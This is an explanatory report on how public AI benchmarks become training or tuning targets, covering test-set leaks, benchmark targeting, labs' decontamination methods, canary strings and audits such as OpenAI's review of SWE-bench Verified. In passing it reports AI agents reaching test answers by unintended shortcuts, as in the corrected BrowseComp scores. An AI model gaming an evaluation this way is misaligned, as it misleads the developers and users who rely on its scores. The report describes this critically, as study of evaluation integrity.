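# Whether public benchmark scores become training or tuning targets for frontier AI labs

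## What it means for a benchmark to become a training target

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Other benchmarks ask for short computer programs, answers to arithmetic word problems or repairs to large software projects. The companies that build large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, usually announce a new model with a list of its benchmark scores. Chief executives recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Bragging rights and the next round of funding are also at stake, according to TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks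 are broken*. Developers therefore have good reason to want higher scores, which they can sometimes get without improving the model.

Benchmark makers traditionally divide their examples into a training set, which developers may train on freely, and a test set, which produces the reported score and which nobody should train on. Many benchmarks for language models have no training set. Rudzicz, in *Train/validation/test splits & cross-validation*, teaches students that a metric is useful only on data the model has never seen. Statistical theory therefore calls for keeping the test set private, but machine-learning researchers publish theirs online, where a company that collects web pages in bulk will eventually collect the test questions too.

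### The stages of training

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers pre-train a model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate worked examples, such as a question with a well-argued answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can decide the reward. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then put the finished model inside a harness, also called scaffolding, made up of the prompts, tools and software that let it plan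 and act.

A benchmark can enter a model's development at several points. The web pages used for pre-training may contain copies of its questions. The supervised fine-tuning examples and reinforcement-learning tasks may resemble the benchmark's items or be the items themselves. Between rounds of post-training, the lab may test the model on the same public benchmarks that later appear in the model's release announcement.

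### What leaked questions do to a score

A model that has trained on a test question can answer it from memory. Take a model that solves 60% of the questions it has not seen. Suppose that 20% of the test set was in its training data, and that it gets 95% of those questions right. Its score is then

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 48 + 19 = 67%.

The extra 7 points equal the leaked share of questions multiplied by the gap between the model's success rates on seen and unseen questions, or 0.2 × (95 − 60). A rival that solves 65% of the questions without having seen any would rank below this model despite being stronger. On a newly written test of the same difficulty, the model with leaked questions in its training would drop back to 60%. The size of the distortion also depends on how good the model already is, since the same leak would have added only one point if the model had solved 90% of unseen questions.

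Now suppose the developer trains the model on thousands of new problems in the style of the test, none of them taken from it, and the model's success rate on all problems of this style rises from 60% to 67%. The published score is the same as in the previous case, but this time the model would do equally well on fresh questions of the same kind. It remains uncertain whether the model has become better at arithmetic in general or only at two-sentence word problems about shopping.

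People discussing benchmark scores most often confuse test-set exposure with benchmark targeting. Test-set exposure means that test questions, their answers or the hidden tests used to grade those answers enter a model's training, by accident or on purpose. Benchmark targeting means optimising a model towards a benchmark without training on its test items. A separate problem, which involves no training, arises when an AI agent with access to files or the web finds the answers while taking the test.

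*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by Yiwei Qin, Muhang Xie, Xuefeng Li and colleagues, names both practices. It introduces the term "benchleaking" for exposure, after finding that some public base models write out test questions that were not in their input. It calls targeting "benchmaxxing" and gives as examples synthesizing similar problems, tuning to a benchmark's answer format and guessing what a grader rewards. "Benchmaxxing" was already in use with a looser meaning. TechTalks, in an article about OpenAI's GPT-5.2, counts direct training on a benchmark as one form of it. An accusation of benchmaxxing may therefore refer to either practice, and the two require different evidence.

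The older academic term, contamination, is also used inconsistently. Most writers use it to mean exposure to the test. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, a 2024 study from the AI company Cohere, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues apply it more broadly to any procedure after which the test no longer counts as unseen, including choosing a model version by its test score.

### Six routes from a benchmark to a score

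The table orders the routes by how close each brings the model to the test itself.

| Route | What it changes | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in training | The model | Test-set exposure; no one defends it |
| The official training split | The model | Benchmark targeting; accepted, since the split exists for this |
| Synthetic lookalikes | The model | Benchmark targeting; disputed |
| Choosing data mixtures and checkpoints by score | The model | Benchmark targeting; accepted in development, misleading if the same score then serves as the final result |
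| Tuning the harness | The system around the model | Targeting of the system; accepted if the developer discloses the set-up |
| Choosing which scores to report | Only what the public sees | Neither exposure nor targeting; common |

Benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data without anyone intending it. Matton and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the problems in HumanEval, a widely used test of short Python programs. Every problem appeared at least 43 times, and the median was 99. A developer that collects code from GitHub will therefore collect these problems too, unless it filters them out. Matton and colleagues also describe a less obvious route. Outsiders who test a commercial model send it the benchmark's questions, which can then enter the training data if the company later trains on a sample of its users' requests.

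Decontamination, the removal of benchmark items from training data, sometimes misses even exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish all its training data. The reinforcement-learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team had filtered its data and was reporting ZebraLogic scores, and has since fixed the error. Few other developers publish enough for an outsider to find such a mistake.

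Reworded copies of test items are harder to classify. Most filters compare strings of text, so changing a variable name or the story around a problem can get a copy past them. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for what they call semantic duplicates. These are training items that are worded differently from a test item, but learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in their CodeForces set of programming competition problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

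One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers have written that function many times for reasons unrelated to MBPP, and if every instance counted as a leak, almost every model would count as contaminated. It seems better to classify training items by their origin. An item counts as exposure if someone made it by paraphrasing the test item. If it arose independently, the model has trained on ordinary material that happens to cover the test. In both cases the score is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar problems, a point Spiesberger and colleagues stress.

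**The official training split.** Some benchmarks come with items published for training. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems, has a training split, and MMLU's public repository offers an auxiliary training set of about 100,000 examples drawn from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. Training on this material is literally targeting the benchmark, but it breaks no convention. It does complicate comparisons, because a model trained on the material will usually outscore an equally able model that was not.

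Developers can also create training data that resembles a benchmark, usually by asking an existing model to write problems and solutions. Matton and colleagues compared HumanEval with *evol-instruct*, a popular collection of about 110,000 synthetic programming prompts, and found many pairs with the same meaning. When they added the collection to the fine-tuning data for one of Cohere's own models, its score rose by 9 points on HumanEval and 2 on MBPP. Its score did not change on LBPP, a harder test of 161 problems that they had commissioned from scratch. They could not tell whether the synthetic data contained disguised copies or simply covered the small range of short interview-style problems. The result comes from one model and one collection, but critics of targeting worry about this kind of gain, which does not extend beyond the benchmark.

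*Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, by Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, reports from controlled experiments that training on data that resembles a benchmark's questions can inflate a score as much as training on the test set itself. TechTalks mentions reports that AI companies also pay human experts large sums to write training examples aimed at Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, but it names no company.

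A developer that builds practice tasks can at least check them for copied benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, which tests whether an agent can do jobs in a computer's command line. The comparison covered identical passages, near-duplicates and overlap in meaning. Such a check cannot show whether people wrote the tasks with the benchmark in mind, and the convention does not forbid them from doing so.

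**Choosing data mixtures and checkpoints by score.** A developer has to decide how much code, mathematics and web text to train on, and which saved version of the model (checkpoint) to release. Nathan Lambert says in the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that developers use benchmark scores to make all of these decisions. Each choice lets a little information about the test into training, even though no test item is included.

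Part of the resulting gain can be luck. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one result is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by test score can produce the same kind of false result. Suppose that 20 checkpoints each have a true success rate of 60%, and that a developer runs them all on a test of 161 problems. Each score would have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points from chance alone. If the scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would average about 67%, the same figure that the leak produced above, with no leak and no improvement. Checkpoints from a single training run share most of their errors, so the real effect would be smaller, and it shrinks further as the test gets longer.

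Matton and colleagues liken selection for the best HumanEval score to "p-hacking", the practice of re-analysing data until a result looks significant. They concede that developers could defend this by treating public benchmarks as development sets, used to guide their work, and users' experience as the true test. That defence holds only to the extent that the benchmark resembles what users do. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) extends the concern to the whole field. When everybody tries to improve on the same benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it, even if no individual laboratory has overfitted.

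The Olmo team's practice is a useful example of the accepted way to use benchmarks as tuning targets. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team used a suite of 43 tasks to steer the development of its base models. It grouped the tasks by ability because it wanted data changes to improve "Code" as a whole rather than a single coding benchmark. It set aside four other benchmarks and did not run the model on them before release.

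The same model can score differently depending on its harness, which includes the instructions it receives, the number of attempts it gets, and its tools for running code. A developer may tune the harness to suit a benchmark. Users benefit if the product comes with the same harness, but otherwise the score describes a system they cannot buy. A comparison of two companies' models can also end up comparing their harnesses instead.

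**Choosing which scores to report** changes neither the model nor its harness. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studies the benchmarks that model builders highlight in their press releases and blog posts. A company could run forty benchmarks and announce only its ten best scores, all of them accurate. It can also publish its own benchmark. TechTalks observes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in late 2025, with GDPval and FACTS respectively, and that each company's models led on its own test.

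### Accident and intent

Targeting is mostly deliberate, since someone has to decide to write problems that resemble the benchmark's or to rank checkpoints by score. The hardest thing to establish about exposure is whether it was intentional. *Measuring what Matters* considers contamination likely even where developers act in good faith, which is plausible given the number of copies of benchmarks on GitHub. Matton and colleagues add that intentional and unintentional exposure have the same net effect on a score's value. Intent still matters to readers who want to know whether to trust the company, and not only how good its model is.

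*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) simulates both cases, which gives some idea of how they might differ. Its mild recipe imitates negligence by mixing the benchmark with 20,000 unrelated training examples and training models on the mixture once. Its intensive recipe imitates cheating by training models on the benchmark alone, three times over. Real cases may not match these recipes. A test set that appears on a hundred websites gets a hundred passes in pre-training without anyone intending it, and a careful cheat could mix the test items with other data.

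The model alone is therefore weak evidence of motive. The developer's conduct is better evidence, such as whether it searched its data for test items, whether it knew that its filter missed paraphrases, and what it did when it found a leak. By that standard, the ZebraLogic leak looks like an accident, because the team left its data open to inspection and corrected the error. A company that learned of such a leak and kept advertising the score would be acting intentionally, even if the questions had entered its data by accident.

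### Goodhart's law and the case for targeting

Critics of benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later generalised this into the version most people now quote, that a measure is no longer a reliable guide once people start aiming at it. Applied to AI, the argument is that a benchmark works only while its scores correlate with the ability it is meant to detect, and that optimising for the score weakens that correlation.

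Goodhart's law is a tendency, and its strength varies by case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results on a score that differs from the true goal by some error. The effect of optimising the score depends on whether the goal or the error more often takes extreme values. If the goal does, a very high score still mostly reflects real success, and raising it remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. For benchmarks, this suggests asking how much of the available improvement comes from skill and how much from tricks.

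Some researchers think it is up to benchmark makers to plan for their tests becoming targets. shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that developers will, and should, try to maximise a benchmark, so its makers should work out the easiest way to raise the score before releasing it. If the easiest way is to acquire the skill being tested, targeting the benchmark builds that skill. For example, a lab that wants a model to repair software has to train it on software repairs and measure whether the training is working.

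Some historical evidence supports this view. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay points to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that companies competed fiercely on during the 2010s. Researchers had every opportunity to overfit to it, yet the models that ranked higher on ImageNet also ranked higher on many other collections of images, although their exact accuracies differed. For language models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the gains of the Olmo team's earlier model on the benchmarks used for development largely carried over to benchmarks the team had kept unseen.

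ImageNet had a fixed training set that every competitor shared, but language-model developers choose their own training data and rarely disclose it, so two models may have had very different amounts of training relevant to a test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the effect of this difference by comparing 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. With the same amount of pre-training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on relevant multiple-choice or mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from chance.

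Memorised questions do not seem to be the main explanation for the newer models' lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage in the original format, in which the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as MMLU-style multiple choice, a large advantage appeared, apparently because the newer models had more training on multiple choice. The comparison included only models with public weights and at most 70 billion parameters, so it does not settle how much of a recent frontier model's lead comes from such training. It does show that targeting a benchmark, without any leaked questions, can account for a lead that looks like several months of progress.

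Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it sharply from training on test data. Whether it misleads anyone depends on what the score is for. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to guide development, and as a certificate, to show to others. A developer misled by a faulty compass wastes a training cycle but can try again, whereas buyers and officials who rely on a faulty certificate can't, and they can't see how much the developer prepared the model for the benchmark. As a modest remedy, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* proposes that developers state in their technical reports which benchmarks they used to make decisions and which they kept unseen until the end.

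## What developers publish about their use of benchmarks

Developers publish benchmark results in two kinds of document. A release announcement gives the scores the company wants the public to see. A system card or technical report is much longer and sometimes also explains how the developer kept test questions out of training and which scores it watched while building the model.

### Scores in release announcements

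Baack and colleagues recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 model releases that 11 developers made in 2025. They counted several sizes of one model as a single release. They left out system cards and technical reports because they were studying how companies advertise to the general public. The researchers picked the developers by how well their models performed in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, and by their presence among the "Notable Models" in Stanford's AI Index. The 11 are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, which makes Olmo), Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

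The announcements named 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most frequent was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%. A buyer who compares two models from their announcements will therefore often find few tests in common. Some of this variety is to be expected, since the study's definition of a model covers image, audio and video generators as well as chatbots, and developers would not be expected to report a mathematics score for an image generator.

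To find the tests that matter across the industry, Baack and colleagues ranked each benchmark by

√(number of developers × number of releases).

The ranking scores each benchmark by multiplying the number of developers that mention it by the number of releases that mention it, then taking the square root, which keeps a company with many releases from dominating. A benchmark that one developer mentions in 25 releases scores 5, while one that five developers mention in 10 releases scores about 7.1. AIME 2025 came first, followed by GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems. A higher score on one of these would reach the widest audience, so they are the obvious candidates for targeting, though the ranking cannot show whether any developer targeted them.

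Developers' choice of benchmarks also changes quickly. Of the benchmarks in use in 2025, 28.1% were from that year and 31.6% were from 2024. Over the year, announcements mentioned tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often and tests of agents more often. One year of data is too little to establish a longer trend, but turnover on this scale limits how long a developer could benefit from tuning a model to any single test.

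Developers do not agree on what a given test measures. LiveCodeBench presents itself as a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's results on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created itself.

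Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now serve more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. This finding is about how developers publicize their models, not how they train them.

Scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. The research organisation Epoch AI found that developers rarely disclose many of the choices that affect a score, such as the prompts, the harness and the service used to access the model, according to The Decoder. Lambert, in *Lecture 12*, treats a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases as noise. While working on Olmo 3, he and his colleagues ran 14 models three times each and found that GPQA scores had a standard deviation of 1.48 points. Companies also reuse each other's published scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 generally takes its figures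 for rival models from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, so any differences in set-up carry over into its comparisons.

### How NVIDIA filters out test questions

Technical reports can disclose much more than announcements. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two models with public weights, describes how the company searched its post-training data in four steps for items from 30 benchmarks.

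1. A program reduced each training sample to its problem statement, the part in which a benchmark question could turn up. It also stripped out template text that recurred throughout a dataset.
2. The program compared the statement with every benchmark question, using two signals. Verbatim overlap is the share of the question's runs of 8 or 13 consecutive words that also occur in the sample. For semantic overlap, a small language model converts passages of both texts into lists of numbers, which are close together when the passages have similar meanings.
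3. For each benchmark question, up to 24 of the closest samples went onto a shortlist. If a pair passed a minimum level of similarity, a judge read both texts. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. It labelled the sample as a direct copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer, a leak of the method, a mere similarity of style, or unrelated. It also rated from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give.
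4. The pipeline removed a sample if the judge had chosen one of the first four labels and a rating of at least 3.

The first signal can miss a copy in which only one word has changed. A 20-word question contains 13 runs of eight consecutive words. Changing the tenth word alters eight of those runs, so the overlap falls to 5/13, or 38%, which is below the 50% that NVIDIA required for this signal. The second signal would probably still catch the copy, because the meaning has hardly changed. However, it also reacts to similar style, which produces false alarms that the judge has to sort out.

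NVIDIA's percentages imply about 23 million training samples and 30,000 benchmark questions, or roughly 700 billion possible pairs, so the judge could not have read them all. Even among the pairs that reached the judge, only about 3% were severe.

The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, around 0.09% of the data. Of these, 14,793 came from the supervised fine-tuning data and 5,878 from the reinforcement-learning data. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accounted for 1,254 of the matched questions. The pipeline also found matches for a quarter of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The eight benchmarks without matches were mostly recent tests of agents or of expert knowledge.

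A leak's effect on a score depends on the share of the test that leaked, so the small percentage of removed samples could be misleading. If a quarter of MATH-500 had stayed in the training data, the effect could have resembled the worked example in the previous section, where a 20% leak added seven points.

Some of the removed samples clearly came from benchmarks. Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese translation, sometimes with a changed final question, such as one asking for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. Task descriptions from Terminal-Bench appeared almost word for word in reinforcement-learning prompts, with new file paths and some added set-up instructions. Long descriptions are unlikely to match this closely by coincidence, so whoever assembled those prompts presumably worked from the benchmark. NVIDIA draws its post-training data from many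 synthetic and curated sources, a practice that can bring in test items somebody else put there. Training tasks that labs buy from outside suppliers carry the same risk. Lambert mentions that the team behind Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model, similarly found test questions from TruthfulQA, HumanEval and MATH in three popular open datasets.

Nobody knows which of the real samples are contaminated, so NVIDIA tested its filtering pipeline on samples it had contaminated itself. It altered every question in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond in 13 ways, at four strengths. Some alterations were mechanical, such as deleting words, cropping the text or burying the question among others. For the rest, a language model paraphrased the question, translated it or restated it in more general terms. NVIDIA used a different model from the judge for this, so that the judge could not recognise its own rewrites.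 It then added unaltered questions from another benchmark in the same field as decoys.

With thresholds set to flag no decoys, verbatim overlap alone found about a quarter of the altered questions, and semantic overlap about half. The judge found 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA Diamond questions, and wrongly flagged one of 12,763 decoys. Together, the three signals caught over 93% of the paraphrases in both sets, but a smaller share of translated GPQA questions (79.4%) and of GPQA questions with many words missing (55.3%).

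NVIDIA considers these figures conservative because its strongest alterations often left the original question unidentifiable. But real contamination may take forms outside the 13, and the test covered only two of the 30 benchmarks. The synthetic test also could not reveal some of the pipeline's gaps. The pipeline checks only problem statements, so it misses leaks confined to the answers. And if a question has more copies than the shortlist can hold, the judge never sees the extra copies and the pipeline keeps them.

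### Filtering the questions and steering by the scores

NVIDIA filtered benchmark questions out of its training data and used the same benchmarks to monitor training and choose checkpoints. One of its reasons for the filtering was that it relied on the scores for these decisions. Leaked questions can mislead the developer as well as the public, and the developer may end up with a worse model.

Suppose that checkpoint A solves 62% of unseen problems and has trained on none of the test questions. Checkpoint B solves only 60% of unseen problems, but a tenth of the test was in its training data, and it gets 95% of those questions right. B then scores

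0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 95 = 63.5%.

If leaked questions make model B outscore model A, the stronger model, a developer that trusts the score will pick B. Without the leaked questions, A scores higher. A company that relies heavily on benchmarks to guide development therefore has more reason to keep them free of leaked questions than one that uses them only for publicity.

Choosing checkpoints by benchmark score lets some luck into the result, even when the training data is clean. NVIDIA, for example, trained a specialised "teacher" model to teach the larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, to use image tools such as cropping and zooming. It used accuracy on three vision benchmarks, V\*, HRBench8K and BabyVision, to guide its choice of checkpoint for the teacher. V\* and BabyVision also appear in the results table for the finished model, and none of the three is on the list of 30 benchmarks that NVIDIA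 checked for leaks. The selection gave Nemotron 3.5 Super no obvious advantage, as it came fourth on both V\* and BabyVision among the five models with scores. NVIDIA ran all of these models itself, under the same settings.

The same report describes benchmark targeting unusually openly. NVIDIA built an RL environment for financial research to train the abilities measured by Finance Agent, a benchmark from the evaluation company Vals AI. It compared its own training questions with the benchmark's categories and generated new questions to fill the gaps. The questions came from the filings of large American companies, and the model had the same tools for searching and reading those filings in training as it would have during evaluation. NVIDIA therefore targeted the benchmark without exposing the model to test items, as long as none of the generated questions duplicates one. The large search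 provides no evidence about whether any do, because Finance Agent is not on the list of 30 either. The main results table contains no Finance Agent score, which suggests that NVIDIA wanted the ability for its customers at least as much as it wanted a score to publicize.

NVIDIA prepared for coding tests in a similar way. Before post-training, it gave the larger model an extra stage of training in which 41% of the material was GitHub issues paired with the code changes that resolved them. SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that test whether a model can fix reported problems in real software, uses the same kind of material. NVIDIA removed SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench items from every source, then judged the stage largely by its effect on those two benchmarks. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked by hand, barely changed with NVIDIA's usual harness but rose by an average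 of 8.6 points with five others. Memorised answers are a poor explanation for this difference, because they should have helped with every harness.

### What other developers disclose

Developers have published checks for overlap between benchmarks and training data since at least 2020. In its paper on GPT-3 that year, OpenAI said that a bug had left some test material in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much. It instead compared the model's scores on full benchmarks with its scores on the items that appeared to be absent from the training data. For the exams in its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI removed the questions that had appeared in the training data, ran the test again, and published the lower of the two scores.

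Anthropic's disclosures in its system cards vary from model to model. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 opens with a chapter on capabilities that spends about four pages on decontamination before giving any results. In its *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported "a striking leap in scores", the kind of result that makes readers suspect leaked questions. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an unofficial summary of that card, Anthropic filtered benchmark items out of its training data. For images it used perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that change little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. But it accepted that some leakage was inevitable, because public benchmarks draw on open-source code, scientific papers and university exams that circulate widely.

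Anthropic therefore also looked for signs of memorization in the finished model's answers. *SWE-bench*, a companion page to the same summary, describes how a Claude model compared each of Mythos Preview's code fixes with the gold patch and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the fix came from memory. Identical code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, but the judging model disregarded overlap that any competent programmer would have produced. Anthropic concluded that contamination did not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. The check addresses the right question, but one Claude model was judging another, and deciding what "any competent programmer" would write requires a lot of judgement.

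Corrections are another form of disclosure. In March 2026, Anthropic revised the scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, which asks an agent to find obscure facts on the web. An improved check had found nine more answers that the agent reached in ways the test's makers did not intend. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. The correction shows that Anthropic kept checking a score after publishing it, though the shortcuts happened during the test and had nothing to do with training.

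The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows why readers should look beyond the section on training data. That section lists deduplication and classification among the methods of cleaning the data but does not mention benchmarks. Some 200 pages later, an appendix contains a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, presumably of web pages that the model could not open during the test.

| Developer | Keeping test items out of training | Related disclosures |
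|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Searched Nemotron 3.5's post-training data for items from 30 benchmarks | Named benchmarks that guided the choice of checkpoints and the design of an RL environment |
| Ai2 | Filtered Olmo 3's data, but missed the ZebraLogic copies at first | Listed the 43 tasks that steered development and four that it held back |
| Anthropic | Filtered text and images for Mythos Preview | Audited SWE-bench answers for signs of memory; corrected Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp scores |
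| OpenAI | Tried to filter GPT-3's data and admitted a bug | Published the lower of two exam scores for GPT-4; later audited SWE-bench Verified |

The table contains only positive disclosures, from documents of different ages, and a developer's absence from it is no evidence about that developer's practice.

These statements also differ in how far an outsider can test them. NVIDIA is releasing its post-training datasets and plans to release the filter, so anyone with enough computing power can look for items the filter missed. Anthropic trains on a proprietary mix of data, so outsiders have only the company's word and what they can infer from the model's behaviour. Critics can still examine a method that a company describes, but a bare denial, such as the one Meta issued when critics accused it of training Llama 4 on test sets, gives them nothing to examine. Admissions of problems, such as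 a bug in a company's own filter, deserve more trust than reassurances, because a company gains little by inventing a problem.

### Canary strings

Benchmark makers can make filtering easier by putting a canary string, a long sequence of characters that would not appear elsewhere by chance, in their files. A developer can then search its training data for the string and drop every document that contains it. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Many later benchmarks built their own strings around the BIG-bench one, so a developer that filters for the original also removes benchmarks it doesn't know about.

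The method depends on developers' cooperation, and it is unclear how well it has worked. According to the LessWrong post, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce the string, and so can the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model cannot guess such a string, so at least one document containing it must have been in the training data. That document may not have contained any test questions, because people also put the string in blog posts and discussions about evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string even though its system card has a section on decontamination. The filtering may have been incomplete, or it may have removed the benchmark files but not the discussions.

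Canary strings also fail when somebody copies a question without the string. They would not have caught a translated MATH-500 problem or a Terminal-Bench task with new file paths, unless the person who copied it had kept the string. A model that cannot produce the string may therefore still have been trained on the questions.

### What developers leave out

Public documents cover only part of labs' internal testing. Lambert says labs work to raise their scores on about 50 priority evaluations and publish a subset at the end. He adds that nobody discloses which public benchmarks a lab used in this way and which it held back. Ai2's disclosures about Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's about its vision teacher are exceptions, but neither organization is among the leading commercial labs. Lambert's figure is an informed outsider's estimate of what those labs do, and it can't establish how any particular lab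 used any particular test.

Which benchmarks a lab tracks also affects what it filters from its training data. Lambert argues that the training splits of MATH and GSM8K are good data, and that it is rational for a lab that doesn't track those benchmarks to train on them. An outsider who later runs such a benchmark may get an inflated score that the lab never sought or advertised. A developer's statement that it "decontaminated" its data is therefore of little use unless it names the benchmarks. NVIDIA's list of these benchmarks, for example, omits LiveCodeBench, although the results table includes a score on it.

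A developer's silence about filtering is harder to interpret than an incomplete list. Readers cannot tell whether the developer filters carefully and regards the details as a trade secret, did not think them worth publishing, or has something to hide. Counting known leaks would be as misleading as guessing the reason for silence, because it would penalise the developers that publish the most, such as Ai2.

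## Whether models can recite benchmark questions and hidden tests

An outsider who cannot search a company's training data can still test the model for signs of what that data contained. In a recall probe, the tester gives the model part of a benchmark, or only its name, and checks whether the model writes out test material that was not in the input. The tester can look for canary strings, test questions, reference answers or the hidden tests that grade an AI agent's work. A model that reproduces a long, arbitrary passage from a benchmark has very probably trained on that passage.

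The strength of this evidence depends on how easily the model could have guessed the passage. A model that had never seen a text but could guess each next word correctly 90% of the time would have a 35% chance of getting ten words in a row right (0.9¹⁰), but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting a hundred right (0.9¹⁰⁰). A model could therefore reproduce a two-line repair to a program by luck, but almost certainly not a complete exam question with its options and answer. Misspellings are especially good evidence, because knowing the subject does not help a model predict them.

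Repeated attempts also make a lucky guess more likely. If each guess has a 5% chance of success and the tester tries 15 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, assuming that the attempts are independent. Hints in the prompt raise it further. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* criticises an older probe that gives the model the first half of a test question and asks for the second, because the first half may contain enough clues to complete it. Another older method looks for test text to which the model assigns an unusually high probability, but this can happen without memorisation.

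A probe that finds no contamination is weak evidence that a model was not trained on the benchmark. A model may benefit from having seen a question even if it cannot repeat it word for word, and reinforcement learning can remove the signs that some detection methods rely on.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests reject correct solutions, and leading models have seen some of the answers.

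SWE-bench consists of problems from 12 open-source Python projects and the gold patches that the projects' programmers wrote to solve them. The model receives a bug report or feature request and the code from before the patch. Its solution must pass hidden tests, some checking that the problem is solved and others that everything else still works. For the Verified version, which OpenAI created in 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these problems and kept 500.

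For the new audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required the solution to be written in one particular way. For example, the tests for a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one change to SymPy, a mathematics library, resolved three issues, but the benchmark describes only one of them and tests for all three.

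*Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a specification asks a program to read JSON and CSV files, a benchmark can fairly test it on a JSON file the developer has never seen, but not on a YAML file. However, an unfair requirement like this can also help detect models that have seen the answer, because a model can meet it only by luck or from outside knowledge.

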